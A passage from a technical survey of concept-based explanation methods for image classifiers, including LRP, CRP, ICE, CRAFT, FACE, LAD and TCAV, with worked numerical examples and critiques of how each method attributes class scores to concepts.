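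These scores measure how well the vectors match Broden's concepts, not whether the concepts affect a class score. More recently, *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) replaced the fixed list of labels with text, so each heatmap has a name such as "pointy ears".

### Detecting a concept and changing the score

*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) argues that a concept needs two directions. The decoding direction is the best for detecting the concept in the activations. The activations move along the encoding direction when the concept becomes stronger. IBD's vectors are classifier weights, so they are decoding directions.

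A concept's encoding and decoding directions can differ. Suppose a layer has two units and a concept raises both equally, so its encoding direction is (1, 1). Something unrelated, such as lighting, affects only unit 2. A good detector has to ignore unit 2, so the decoding direction is (1, 0). If the concept has a strength of 2 and the lighting adds 3 to unit 2, the activations are (2, 5), and the detector correctly gives 2.

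Now suppose the class weights are (0, 1), which makes the class score 5. IBD would give the concept a coefficient of 0, because (1, 0) doesn't help reproduce (0, 1), and would assign the whole score to the residual. But each increase of 1 in the concept's strength raises the score by 1, so the concept contributed 2.

Doumanoglou and colleagues therefore learn both directions together, again without labels. They no longer require the detectors to be at right angles. Training also uses the network's later layers, by favouring detectors whose outputs are uncertain where the network's prediction is uncertain.

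At each location in the image, a concept contribution map multiplies the concept's strength, which comes from the decoding direction, by the effect of that strength on the class, which comes from the encoding direction. A concept presence map uses only the decoding direction and a threshold to show where the concept is.

### What a deepfake detector responds to

Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026), in *Why Fake?*, applied this method to an Xception network that classifies faces as real or fake. The network was trained on FaceForensics++, a collection of real and manipulated videos. They tried extracting between 12 and 24 concepts and used 16, taken from a late layer.

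The researchers named the concepts by measuring how much each concept's presence map overlapped with parts of the face, testing whether strengthening the concept pushed the prediction towards "real" or "fake", and looking at the patches with the strongest responses. The names include "fake-mouth", "fake-eyes" and "real-nose". One concept never became active and has no name.

The concept names are easy to misread. "Fake-neck" was present in about 96% of the real training images, so the network can detect it in an unaltered neck. "Fake-forehead" was present in almost every image, real or fake, but had a negligible effect on the prediction, so a presence map would mark it clearly while a contribution map should show little.

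Vanian and colleagues measure contributions from a different baseline than IBD does. They create an artificial set of activations in which every detector is exactly at its threshold, and split the difference between the image's class score and the baseline's score into concept contributions and, again, a residual. For one correctly identified fake, they show the contributions next to a Grad-CAM heatmap. Among the concept maps for a fake, "fake-eyes" and "fake-mouth" marked the eyes and mouth.

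They also tested the concepts by changing them inside the network. In one experiment, they replaced the concept strengths in one image's activations with those of a second image and checked whether the prediction now matched the second image's. It did in 87.3% of cases. About 78% of the test images were fake, so if the researchers paired images at random, roughly 66% of pairs would have matched without any change, assuming mostly correct predictions. The concepts clearly affect the prediction, but the 87.3% figure overstates how much.

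In the other experiment, the researchers added or removed selected concepts in images that the network had misclassified, and corrected 99.8% of the errors. This shows that the encoding directions can control the output, but those concepts may not have caused the original errors, because a large enough change in any direction that affects the score could reverse a prediction. The concepts are also specific to this network and its training data, so a different detector would need a new set.

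## Tracing the class score back through a single unit

IBD divides a class score at the last convolutional layer, where a simple sum may connect the activations to the score. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) repeats the division at every earlier layer until it reaches the pixels. It needs no labelled concepts, and it gives every unit in the network a share of the score.

### Sharing out relevance

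*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) calls a neuron's share of the class score its relevance. In a convolutional layer, each cell of each activation map counts as a separate neuron. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the chosen class, whose relevance is its score, and divides each neuron's relevance among its inputs.

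An input's contribution to a neuron is its activation multiplied by the weight of the connection. The basic rule divides relevance in proportion to these contributions:

Relevance passed to an input = neuron's relevance × input's contribution / total contributions

If a neuron has a relevance of 4 and its two inputs contributed 6 and 2, the first input receives 4 × 6/8 = 3 and the second receives 4 × 2/8 = 1. Most inputs feed several neurons, so LRP adds up the relevance each input receives from them before moving down a layer. The relevance in every layer adds up to the class score, apart from what the biases absorb. This property is called conservation.

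*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) points out that the rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions almost cancel, because their total approaches zero. If the contributions are 5 and −4.9, the total is 0.1, and the rule splits a relevance of 4 into 200 and −196. These still add up to 4, but they would dominate the heatmap.

The epsilon rule moves the total away from zero by adding a small number, ε, to a positive total or subtracting it from a negative one. With ε at 0.9, which is unusually large but makes the arithmetic easy, the two inputs receive 20 and −19.6. These add up to 0.4, so the other 3.6 of the relevance is lost. A larger ε gives steadier maps but loses more relevance.

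Other rules divide the relevance differently. The table shows how four of them divide a relevance of 4 between inputs that contributed 6 and −2:

| Rule | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6 | −2 |
| Epsilon, with ε = 1 | 4.8 | −1.6 |
| Positive contributions only | 4 | 0 |
| Flat, which gives every input the same share | 2 | 2 |

Bach and colleagues define LRP by conservation, which they acknowledge different rules can satisfy. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) notes that the rules differ in how sparse their maps are and how much negative evidence they show. Researchers often use different rules in different parts of the same network.

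### Keeping only one unit

LRP computes a relevance for every unit, but its heatmap adds them all together. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), which Achtibat and colleagues first posted in 2022 and published in 2023, separates them with a mask:

1. Run the photograph through the network and store the activations.
2. Start from the score of one class and pass its relevance back to a chosen layer.
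3. Keep the relevance of one unit, at every position in its activation map, and set the relevance of all other units in that layer to zero.
4. Pass the remaining relevance back to the pixels.

The result is a heatmap for one class and one unit. Keeping several units in the same layer gives their combined heatmap. Keeping one unit in each of two layers gives only the relevance that passed through both units.

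The maps of all units in a layer add up to the full heatmap for the class, because the mask doesn't change the fractions in which LRP divides relevance further down. These fractions depend on the stored activations and the weights. For example, suppose a layer has two units with relevances of 3 and 1. The first passes two thirds of its relevance to the left pixel and one third to the right pixel, and the second passes everything to the right pixel. The first unit's map is then 2 on the left and 1 on the right, the second's is 0 and 1, and the full heatmap is 2 and 2.

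| | Left pixel | Right pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 only | 2 | 1 |
| Unit 2 only | 0 | 1 |
| Both units | 2 | 2 |

This also holds for the epsilon rule, although the full heatmap then adds up to less than the class score. In a ResNet, some relevance can bypass a layer through shortcut connections, and the maps of that layer's units don't include that relevance.

Achtibat and colleagues rank units by their contribution to the class score, which is each unit's relevance summed over all positions. At the last convolutional layer of a pooled network, the basic rule gives the same contributions as CAM, so the two units in the earlier example would contribute 1 and 0.5 to the "cat" score. CRP can also rank units in earlier layers, for which CAM has no weights.

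A unit's contribution can be hard to guess from the class heatmap. In one photograph of a dog, the "fur" unit contributed more than the "eye" unit, but the eye looked brighter because its relevance was concentrated in fewer pixels.

### Reference images chosen by relevance

CRP shows what a unit detects by displaying the unit's heatmap with reference images, which are other photographs that illustrate the unit's pattern. Achtibat and colleagues choose the photographs in which the unit has the highest relevance, whereas the usual choice is those that activate it most strongly. They call their method Relevance Maximization. They crop each photograph to the unit's receptive field and can black out the parts with little relevance in the unit's heatmap.

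The two choices differ because a strong response can have no effect on later layers. Suppose a neuron in the next layer subtracts unit B's activation from unit A's and then applies a ReLU:

| | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation of unit A | 10 | 5 |
| Activation of unit B | 12 | 1 |
| Neuron's output | 0 | 4 |
| Relevance of unit A, if the neuron's relevance equals its output | 0 | 5 |

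Choosing by activation would select photograph 1, although unit A had no effect there. Choosing by relevance would select photograph 2.

Photographs of brightly coloured cars, bananas and artichokes activated one unit in a VGG-16 network most strongly, but the unit was most relevant to the classes "alligator", "limousine" and "crocodile". It was the second most relevant unit in its layer for the top alligator photograph, with 5.1% of the relevance. It ranked 27th, with 0.8%, for the ambulance photograph that activated it most.

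Researchers can also use relevance to choose reference images for a particular class. One unit was most relevant to "strawberry", "ambulance" and "hen", and the images for these classes showed red berries, red stripes and red combs or wattles. However, reference images do not always reveal what a unit detects. For a photograph of a koala, several of the top units marked the face, but the researchers could not tell them apart by what they detected.

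Achtibat and colleagues suggest looking at both a unit's activation, which shows what it responds to, and its relevance, which shows how the network uses it, at least according to the chosen rules. Collecting the images from 50,000 photographs took between 21 and 27 minutes on one graphics card, and masking the images took about as long or longer. Explaining a new photograph then took less than a second.

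### The concept atlas

The ordinary heatmap for the northern flicker mainly marked the head. CRP found units that the researchers named "dots", "red spot", "black eyes" and "elongated dots and stripes". The dotted texture, mostly on the torso, contributed most. The reference images for "red spot" were all red, which suggests that colour also mattered.

A concept atlas combines such maps in one picture. It divides the photograph into superpixels, which are small regions of similar pixels, and adds up each unit's relevance within each region. Each region's colour shows the unit with the highest total, and an overlaid pattern shows the unit with the second highest. In the flicker's atlas, "red spot" and "black eyes" dominate the head, while the "dots" units fill most of the upper body. "Red spot" also ranks second in part of the tail, where the network had used a red stripe in the feathers.

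The atlas is easier to read than a stack of heatmaps, but it does not show how close the units' contributions were in each region. A unit that ranks third in every region would not appear, even if its total contribution were large.

CRP can also show which units in an earlier layer supplied a unit's relevance. In a photograph of a bee-eater, the relevance of a unit for "animal on branch" came largely from units for wood and colourful feathers. This breakdown can help when the reference images are ambiguous.

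### Removing the most relevant units

Achtibat and colleagues tested the ranking on 250 photographs that VGG-16 classified with a probability above 50%. For each photograph, they switched off the 512 units of a late convolutional layer one at a time, starting with the most relevant. Switching off the first 20 units reduced the network's output for the class by 95% on average. When they started with the least relevant units, the output stayed high until only a few units were left on.

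This test is more specific than the one for the sparse linear model, because it uses a separate ranking for each photograph. But the second result is partly due to the order of removal. The test removes units with negative relevance first, and removing evidence against a class usually raises its score.

It took far more units to account for the explanation than to destroy the prediction. On average, the top 100 units held 95% of the positive relevance, while displays usually show about five units. For one photograph of a tabby cat, the most relevant unit in another VGG-16 layer had 5.8% of the relevance, so the top five together held at most 29%.

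### Watermarks and buttons

In a photograph of a safe, the ordinary heatmap highlighted a horizontal band that contained a watermark. Achtibat and colleagues found the units with the most relevance in that band. For one of these units, the reference images chosen by activation showed thin white lines, such as whiskers and spider webs, while those chosen by relevance mostly showed written characters.

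The researchers switched off the 20 units most relevant to the band and found that the watermark had helped the network but was not decisive. They then searched for other photographs in which one of these units was highly relevant, and found similar watermarks in classes including "whistle", "mop", "screw" and "can opener". The same unit also helped the network recognize a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so deleting it could reduce accuracy on those classes.

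Another experiment examined units that respond to buttons and keys. In photographs of remote controls and laptops, the units' activation maps looked partly alike, but the relevance of each unit depended on the class. Two units for round buttons counted in favour of "remote control" and against "laptop", while a unit for keyboard keys did the reverse. A method that enlarges activation maps would not show this difference unless it also showed each unit's contribution.

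### A test with black borders

For a human study in September 2022, Achtibat and colleagues trained two VGG-16 networks on photographs. A black border helped the first network to predict the label because it appeared only in certain classes, but it didn't help the second, whose training photographs all had one. In the examples shown to participants, cropping out the border lowered the first network's class score by 31.2% on average and changed the second's by less than 2%.

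The researchers recruited 125 people online and assigned 25 to each of five explanation methods. Each person saw 14 explanations, seven from each network, and judged whether the border had affected the prediction. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP with reference images | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
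| SHAP, which measures the effect of hiding image regions | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| LRP | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |

Participants were most accurate with CRP, by a statistically significant margin, even though they rated it the least clear. Those who saw integrated gradients were the most confident but did little better than chance.

The comparison doesn't show how much of CRP's advantage came from its heatmaps, because its users also saw reference images and a suggested name for each of four units. A program generated the names, and the researchers edited them where they thought it necessary. Participants knew they were looking for a border, which is easier than discovering an unknown artifact.

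### The network's own link, with a choice of rules

CRP avoids the main weakness of the fitted sparse model, which can select a unit that predicts the label without affecting the class score. The proportional rules give no relevance to a unit whose outgoing weights are zero or that did not respond to the photograph.

But a unit's relevance can differ from the effect of removing it. In photograph 2 of the ReLU example, unit A has a relevance of 5, but switching it off would lower the neuron's output by only 4, from 4 to 0. Under the rule that counts only positive contributions, unit A's relevance would be 4. The ranking of units can therefore depend on the rules as well as on the network.

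The fine detail in heatmaps from some LRP rules needs the same caution as the detail in guided backpropagation heatmaps. When two units respond in the same place, the reference images may be a better way to tell them apart.

CRP's standard form also treats each unit as one concept. The VGG-16 unit that responded to both cars and coarse patterns doesn't fit this assumption, and one concept may be spread over several units. Achtibat and colleagues allow for groups of units, but someone has to choose the groups.

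### Later uses and extensions

*Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022) extended CRP to networks that outline or locate objects. *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) also covers such networks and describes a follow-up method, PCX, that summarizes a network's behaviour over a whole dataset as a set of prototypes.

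The technique also works on inputs other than photographs. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) applies CRP to a convolutional network that takes DNA sequences as input. CRP traces relevance from the output for one cell type back through one filter, and the resulting map shows which bases contributed to that output through that filter.

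*LLEXICORP* (2025) builds explanations for end users from CRP's ranked units, heatmaps and reference images. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) describes a unit's relevance for a class as the joint relevance of two neurons, one inside the network and one at the output. Its framework also covers LRP and Relevance Maximization.

*FaCT* (2025) replaces single units with concepts obtained by decomposing a layer's output, and expresses each class score as an exact sum of their contributions. It can split a later concept's activation among earlier concepts in the same way. In one example, an early "curve" concept contributed 2.9% of the activation of a later "wheel" concept.

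## Concepts found by factorizing activations

With CRP, someone has to decide which units together form a concept. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) argue in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* that a single unit often carries too little information to mean much on its own. Their method, ICE, looks for groups of units that tend to respond together. It needs no labelled concepts because it finds the groups by matrix factorization, which rewrites a large table of numbers as the product of two smaller ones.

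### Directions and strengths

ICE takes the last convolutional layer and builds a table V with one row for every location in every photograph and one column for every unit. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) then splits the table:

V = SP + U

P contains a few directions, each a fixed mixture of units. S contains the strength of each direction at each location, and U is the remainder that the directions don't account for. NMF makes U as small as possible while keeping every number in S and P at zero or above, so the directions cannot cancel one another.

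The following example has one photograph, a 2 by 2 grid and three units. Direction A is (2, 1, 0) and direction B is (0, 1, 3).

| Location | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Strength of A | Strength of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Top right | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Unit 2 responds to both concepts, so its activation map covers the whole photograph. The strength maps separate the two concepts, with (2, 1 / 0, 1) for A and (0, 0 / 1, 1) for B. Each strength map becomes a heatmap for one concept when it is enlarged to the size of the photograph. ICE shows what a concept means by displaying the training photographs with the highest average strength and highlighting the areas where the rescaled map exceeds 0.5, but a person has to name the concept.

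### Where the class enters

ICE factorizes the activations from photographs of one class at a time, so each class has its own directions. The directions describe what recurs in the photographs, which is not necessarily what the network uses. Photographs of parachutes would probably produce a direction for sky even if sky had no effect on the "parachute" score.

The final layer supplies the missing link. If w is the list of a class's weights in a pooled network, then:

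Class score = mean(S)Pw + mean(U)w + bias

Pw gives each direction an exact weight that is the same for every photograph. The second term is the residual. Suppose the class weights in the example are (1, 2, −1). Direction A then has a weight of 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4, and direction B has 1 × 2 − 3 × 1 = −1. Their mean strengths are 1 and 0.5, so A contributes 4, B contributes −0.5, and the score is 3.5 before the bias. IBD allows only positive coefficients, but ICE can show that a concept counted against the class.

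Earlier layers have no such formula, so ICE has to estimate the weights from average gradients, as TCAV does. These weights can differ between photographs.

To test how much the factorization loses, Zhang and colleagues replaced the activations of a ResNet-50 with the rebuilt version, SP, and compared the resulting predictions with the originals. They tested all 1,000 ImageNet classes with 5 to 50 directions each. Principal component analysis, a standard factorization that allows negative numbers, preserved the predictions best. NMF was close behind, and clustering, which assigns each location to a single concept, did worst. The researchers still preferred NMF because people in their study found its concepts easier to interpret.

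### CRAFT: crops, sub-concepts and Sobol indices

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) also uses NMF, but on crops. It collects the photographs that the network assigns to a class, correctly or not, cuts them into crops, and averages each crop's activations over all locations, so each row of the table represents one crop. For the class "chain saw", the concepts seemed to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

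They criticize ICE for treating grass at the top of a photograph and grass at the bottom as different concepts. This criticism seems doubtful, because ICE uses the same directions at every location and its factorization doesn't tie any direction to a position.

Averaging over a crop discards the location, so CRAFT draws its heatmaps by calculating how a concept's strength would change if the activations changed slightly. This gradient is difficult to calculate because the strength comes from an optimization, not a formula, so CRAFT uses implicit differentiation. Grad-CAM or a similar method can then start from the concept's strength instead of the class score.

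In one example, a ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a "shovel". An ordinary heatmap did not explain the error. The two concepts that CRAFT found most influential, which the researchers named "dirt" and "ski pants", marked the ground and the astronaut's legs. The researchers suggest that the network learned these concepts from photographs of people digging or clearing snow.

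Some concepts mix several things, perhaps because late layers bring all images of a class closer together. CRAFT therefore has a recursive step, which takes the 10% of crops in which the concept is strongest and factorizes their activations again at an earlier layer. This splits "parachute" concepts, for instance, into more specific sub-concepts. When Fel and colleagues showed people a crop and asked whether it fitted better with the original concept or the sub-concept, they chose the sub-concept about three quarters of the time. In a second test, people had to find the one crop out of five that came from a different concept. Sub-concepts raised accuracy from 61% to 67% among non-experts and from 70% to 75% among experts, but the difference among experts was not statistically significant.

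CRAFT measures a concept's importance with a total Sobol index, a statistic from sensitivity analysis:

1. Multiply each concept's strength by a random number between 0 and 1.
2. Rebuild the activations and calculate the class score.
3. Repeat this many times and record how much the score varies.
4. Find how much of that variation remains, on average, when only one concept's random number changes. Divided by the total variation, this is the concept's index.

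The Sobol index includes interactions, where one concept matters only if another is present. On more than 100,000 images, adding or removing concepts in the order of their Sobol indices changed the class score faster than doing so in the order given by TCAV.

However, a Sobol index differs from a contribution because variance depends on the square of each concept's effect. In the example above, the score is 4 times one random number minus 0.5 times another, so the indices are 16 / 16.25, or 98%, and 0.25 / 16.25, or 2%. Squaring exaggerates the larger concept's share and removes the sign, so a concept that strongly opposed the class would look as important as one that strongly supported it.

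### FACE: keeping the predictions the same

A small error in the reconstructed activations can still change the prediction if the final layer is sensitive to the error's direction. *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) showed this with photographs that a ResNet-34 had classified correctly. For the class "train", the network gave the right label for only 40% of CRAFT's reconstructions.

FACE adds a second term to the NMF objective:

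Loss = reconstruction error + λ × KL(p, q)

Here p is the set of class probabilities from the original activations, and q is the set from the rebuilt ones. KL divergence measures how far q is from p and is zero when they are equal. The number λ sets the strength of the new term.

FACE's explanations sometimes differ from CRAFT's. For rabbit photographs, CRAFT ranked the head first, while FACE ranked the fur on the body first. On 10 ImageNet classes with ResNet-34, the mean divergence was 0.220 for FACE, 0.240 for CRAFT and 0.359 for ICE. The gap was wider for MobileNetV2, a smaller network, where FACE had 0.221 and CRAFT had 0.400.

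It's unclear how much of this comes from the new term. In a separate set of runs on ImageNet, Bhusal and colleagues varied λ. The divergence was 0.302 both at 10⁻⁵, the value they recommend for ImageNet, and at 10⁻²⁵, where the term is far too small to matter. Larger values made it worse. Starting values had a much clearer effect. For the class "golf", replacing a random starting point with a structured one raised FACE's score on a deletion test, explained below, from 0.39 to 0.92. Factorization methods can therefore be compared fairly only if they start in the same way. One result favours the new term: replacing KL divergence with the squared difference between class scores lowered the deletion score from 0.891 to 0.824 across the 10 classes.

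Preserving the prediction also doesn't guarantee that the individual concepts are right. Different sets of strengths and directions can have the same product, and both parts of FACE's loss depend only on that product, so minimizing the loss can't determine which set matches the features that the network combines.

Akpudo, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TraNCE*, argue that a weighted sum of directions is too simple for networks that distinguish similar classes, such as bird species. They instead use a variational autoencoder, a small neural network that compresses the activations and rebuilds them. They also propose a score that combines the accuracy of the rebuilt predictions with their consistency. A non-linear decoder may fit the activations better, but the class score no longer divides exactly into one term per concept, as it does in ICE.

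### LAD: fixing the names first

All these methods leave the naming until last. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, a July 2026 paper that shares an author with FACE, describes Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), which reverses the order. It works as follows for each class:

1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, proposes 25 visible features in two or three words each, such as "pointy ears". Filters remove the class name, vague words and near-duplicates.
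2. The method draws a small red circle on the photograph at each position of a grid, usually 7 by 7. CLIP, the system that matches images with text, scores how well each circled version fits each phrase. The 49 scores for a phrase form its similarity map.
3. LAD uses these maps as the strengths and does not change them. It learns only the directions, choosing those that best rebuild the classifier's activations.
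4. For a new photograph, LAD keeps the directions and estimates new strengths from the classifier's activations. These new strengths, rescaled and enlarged, are the heatmaps.

LAD's third step is a much simpler problem than ordinary NMF because S is already known and only P is unknown, and it has a single best error. The fourth step doesn't use CLIP, so the final heatmap for "pointy ears" shows where the classifier's activations fit the learned direction, not where CLIP detects ears.

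This prevents LAD from just copying CLIP's output, but it also weakens the guarantee that the names are accurate. LAD attaches a phrase to a direction based on CLIP's maps for the training photographs. If the classifier has no feature for pointy ears, LAD will still learn the direction that best fits the map, and that direction may represent the whole head. The researchers report that optimization gives such phrases little weight. They also show that the map for "maple neck" marks the neck of the guitar in several photographs, while FACE's leading concept marks a different part each time.

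### Inserting and deleting concepts

Researchers usually compare these methods by ranking the concepts by importance, then adding or removing them inside the network, much as older tests reveal or hide pixels.

- **Concept deletion** sets the strengths of the top concepts to zero, one after another, and rebuilds the activations each time. The score is the average drop in accuracy.
- **Concept insertion** starts with every strength at zero and restores the top concepts one after another. The score is the average accuracy along the way.

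For r concepts, Bhusal and colleagues define the deletion score as:

Deletion = sum of the accuracy drops after removing 1, 2, … r concepts / (r + 1)

Higher is better for both scores. A high deletion score means that the prediction fails without the top concepts, and a high insertion score means that a few of them are enough to restore it. The LAD researchers compared the methods on a ResNet-34 and 500 ImageNet classes, with 25 concepts per class:

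| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| LAD | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 |
| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 |
| ICE | 0.907 | 0.545 |

LAD scores best on insertion and FACE scores best on deletion. On a ResNet-50 trained on scenes, these two methods ranked in the same order relative to each other. The researchers attribute FACE's better deletion score to the fact that it can use any direction that affects the prediction, whether or not that direction has a name.

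Neither the deletion score nor the insertion score can reach 1. Under FACE's formulas, 25 concepts can score at most 25/26, or 0.962, for deletion, and 0.98 for insertion if accuracy starts at zero. LAD and FACE are therefore close to the limits. The limits also rise with the number of concepts. LAD's deletion score rose from 0.860 with 10 concepts to 0.902 with 25, but the limit rose from 0.909 to 0.962, so the score came no closer to the limit.

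Scores near the limits mean that the first one or two concepts almost entirely determine the label. For FACE, removing the top concept alone usually changed the label. This would happen if the concept were essential, but a poor factorization could produce the same result. Suppose one direction were the average activation of all photographs of the class, and the other 24 hardly responded. Restoring the first direction would usually restore the label, and removing it would change the label. Both scores would be excellent, even though the method would not have separated the evidence. The tests show that the top concepts matter together with everything mixed into them, but they don't show that each concept is a distinct feature.

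### What the language anchor does

The researchers tested whether the fixed maps matter by letting the method learn the strengths as well, which turns it back into ordinary NMF on the same activations. Accuracy on the rebuilt activations did not change, but the insertion score fell from 0.973 to 0.942 and the deletion score fell from 0.902 to 0.507.

They conclude that language steers the method towards directions that matter to the classifier. The anchor changes the result, but language may not be the reason. Without the anchor, the method scored about as low as ICE, which also factorizes individual locations, while FACE reached 0.939 without language. Fixing the strengths might help regardless of what the maps contain, for instance by forcing each direction to explain activations over a wide area. Repeating the experiment with maps for unrelated phrases, such as guitar parts for photographs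 of cats, would separate the two explanations.

LAD's success also varies with the type of image. Its deletion score was 0.954 for retinal photographs but 0.418 for photographs of skin lesions, where FACE and CRAFT scored lower still. Many of the skin concepts marked the edge of the lesion and the skin around it instead of the interior, which dermatologists usually consider more important. The researchers present this as a limitation.

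### Percentages of the wrong total

For a single photograph, LAD lists the named concepts with a percentage beside each one. It is tempting to read these as shares of the class score, as in IBD. LAD calculates them from the strengths and directions alone:

Share of a concept = (length of its strength map × length of its direction) / total of these products for all concepts

Length here means the L2 norm, which Oramas and colleagues also used. The formula doesn't contain the class weights, so the percentage measures how much a concept helps rebuild the activations, not how much it affects the label.

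The three-unit example shows how much the two can differ. Concept A has a strength map of length √6 and a direction of length √5, and their product is 5.48. For concept B, the lengths are √2 and √10, and the product is 4.47.

| | Concept A | Concept B |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the class score, as in ICE | 4 | −0.5 |
| Sobol index, as in CRAFT | 98% | 2% |
| Share of the reconstruction, as in LAD | 55% | 45% |

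LAD would assign 45% to B, although B slightly lowered the class score. If another class had the weights (0, 0, 1), B would supply that class's entire score, but the percentages would still be 55% for A and 45% for B. They could badly mislead a viewer who wants to know why the network predicted the label.

The problem is simple to solve in the pooled networks that LAD mostly explains. Multiplying each direction by the class weights and by its mean strength gives its contribution, as in ICE, and a residual would show what the 25 phrases leave out. The insertion and deletion tests measure how accuracy changes as concepts are added or removed in order, so their results don't validate the percentages.

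### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that also describes activations as combinations of directions, but it learns many more of them, and only a few are active for any input. Researchers have recently begun using sparse autoencoders to link features in convolutional classifiers to classes.

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) used integrated gradients to estimate how much each unit in several layers of a ResNet-50 contributed to the highest class score for each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They then trained sparse autoencoders on these contributions, rather than on the activations, to decompose them into recurring patterns they call modes. A unit that responds strongly without affecting the score has almost no influence on a mode, whereas in NMF it could dominate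 a direction.

The autoencoder received no class labels, yet its modes matched ImageNet classes more closely than modes learned from activations did, especially in the middle of the network. Melander and colleagues took the two modes that best matched the class "black widow" and switched off the 2% of units with the largest weights. The network lost much of its ability to recognize black widows but classified other classes almost as well as before.

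The modes are also mapped back onto photographs to show which parts of the image combined to produce the output. Sparse autoencoders have thus now been used to produce class-specific heatmaps for convolutional networks. The ablation supports the choice of units but does not test whether the maps locate each mode correctly.

*Projecting Assumptions* (2025), a paper on sparse autoencoders in general, contains similar pictures for five classes (including "tench" and "church") of Imagenette, a small image dataset. The pictures show where eight of the learned features appear.

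## Concept directions learned from example images or text

Some methods start with a concept that a person has chosen, such as "striped", and learn its direction in the network's activations from example images or a phrase. The direction is therefore named from the start, whereas factorization methods usually find directions first and name them later. Because the concept comes from outside the network, a clear heatmap of it doesn't prove that the network uses it.

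### TCAV: a number for each concept

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, which they published in 2018. A user who wants to know whether stripes matter for the class "zebra" collects photographs of striped things and a second set of random photographs. TCAV then works as follows:

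1. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at a chosen layer.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The concept vector is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped examples.
3. For each zebra photograph, calculate the gradient of the "zebra" score, multiply it by the concept vector entry by entry, and add the products. The result is the rate at which the score changes as the activations move along the vector.
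4. Report the fraction of zebra photographs for which this rate is positive.

If the gradient is (3, −1) and the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8), the rate is 1.8 − 0.8 = 1, so this photograph counts towards the fraction.

The fraction, called the TCAV score, depends only on the signs of the rates, not their size. Suppose five zebra photographs have rates of 2, 3, 1, 4 and −1 for "striped", and rates a hundred times smaller for "grass". Both concepts score 0.8, because four of the five rates are positive. At the last convolutional layer of a pooled network, the gradient is the same for every photograph, so a single concept vector can only score 0 or 1.

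Training on any two sets of photographs produces a vector, even if both sets are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random photographs, and accept a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5.

That test can't show whether the vector represents the intended concept. The vector represents whatever distinguishes the examples from the random photographs, including things the user didn't intend. When the researchers used a vector for "CEO" to sort pictures of stripes, the three closest matches were pinstripes, probably because the example photographs showed suits and ties.

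TCAV describes a whole class and produces no heatmap. Its concept vector has an entry for every cell of every activation map, but these entries reflect where the concept appeared in the examples, so they don't show where it is in a new photograph.

### ACE: finding the examples automatically

With TCAV, users can test only the concepts they think of. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019), Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues proposed ACE, which collects the example images for each concept automatically. It takes 50 photographs of a class and divides each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects, parts and textures. ACE enlarges each segment to the network's input size, groups segments with similar activations, and discards those that fit their group poorly. Each remaining group is a concept, and its TCAV score measures its importance.

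For "police van", the important concepts included the tyres and the police logo. For "basketball", players' jerseys ranked above the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 training photographs and found jerseys in 48 of them.

They also tested whether the concepts were enough for a prediction. For each of 100 classes, they scattered pieces of the four most important concepts over a blank image. In 20 classes, the network labeled more than 80% of these collages correctly. The network therefore seems to use the jerseys as evidence, even though they aren't part of a basketball.

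ACE shows each concept as a set of cut-out image segments, but a simple image-processing program draws the segments' outlines, not the network. ACE also doesn't name the concepts. When 30 people described each concept in one word, an average of 56% chose the most common word or a synonym.

### Visual-TCAV: a map and an attribution

*Visual-TCAV* (2024) returns to concepts chosen by the user and adds each concept's location and contribution for each photograph. It calculates the concept vector by subtracting the average activation of random photographs from the average activation of the concept's examples. It then averages the vector over all positions, leaving one number per unit.

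These numbers replace the class weights in a CAM-style heatmap, with negative values set to zero. To make maps comparable between photographs, Visual-TCAV rescales them using two reference levels, one typical of strong responses in the concept's examples and the other typical of random photographs. Values at or below the random level become 0, and values at or above the concept level become 1.

The map doesn't depend on the class. The class enters through integrated gradients, taken here between all-zero activations and the real ones. This gives every cell of every activation map a share of the class score. The method discards negative shares and rescales the rest, so that they add up to 1 for the class whose score rises most. The concept's attribution is then:

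Attribution = sum over all cells of M × (p₁G₁ + p₂G₂ + …)

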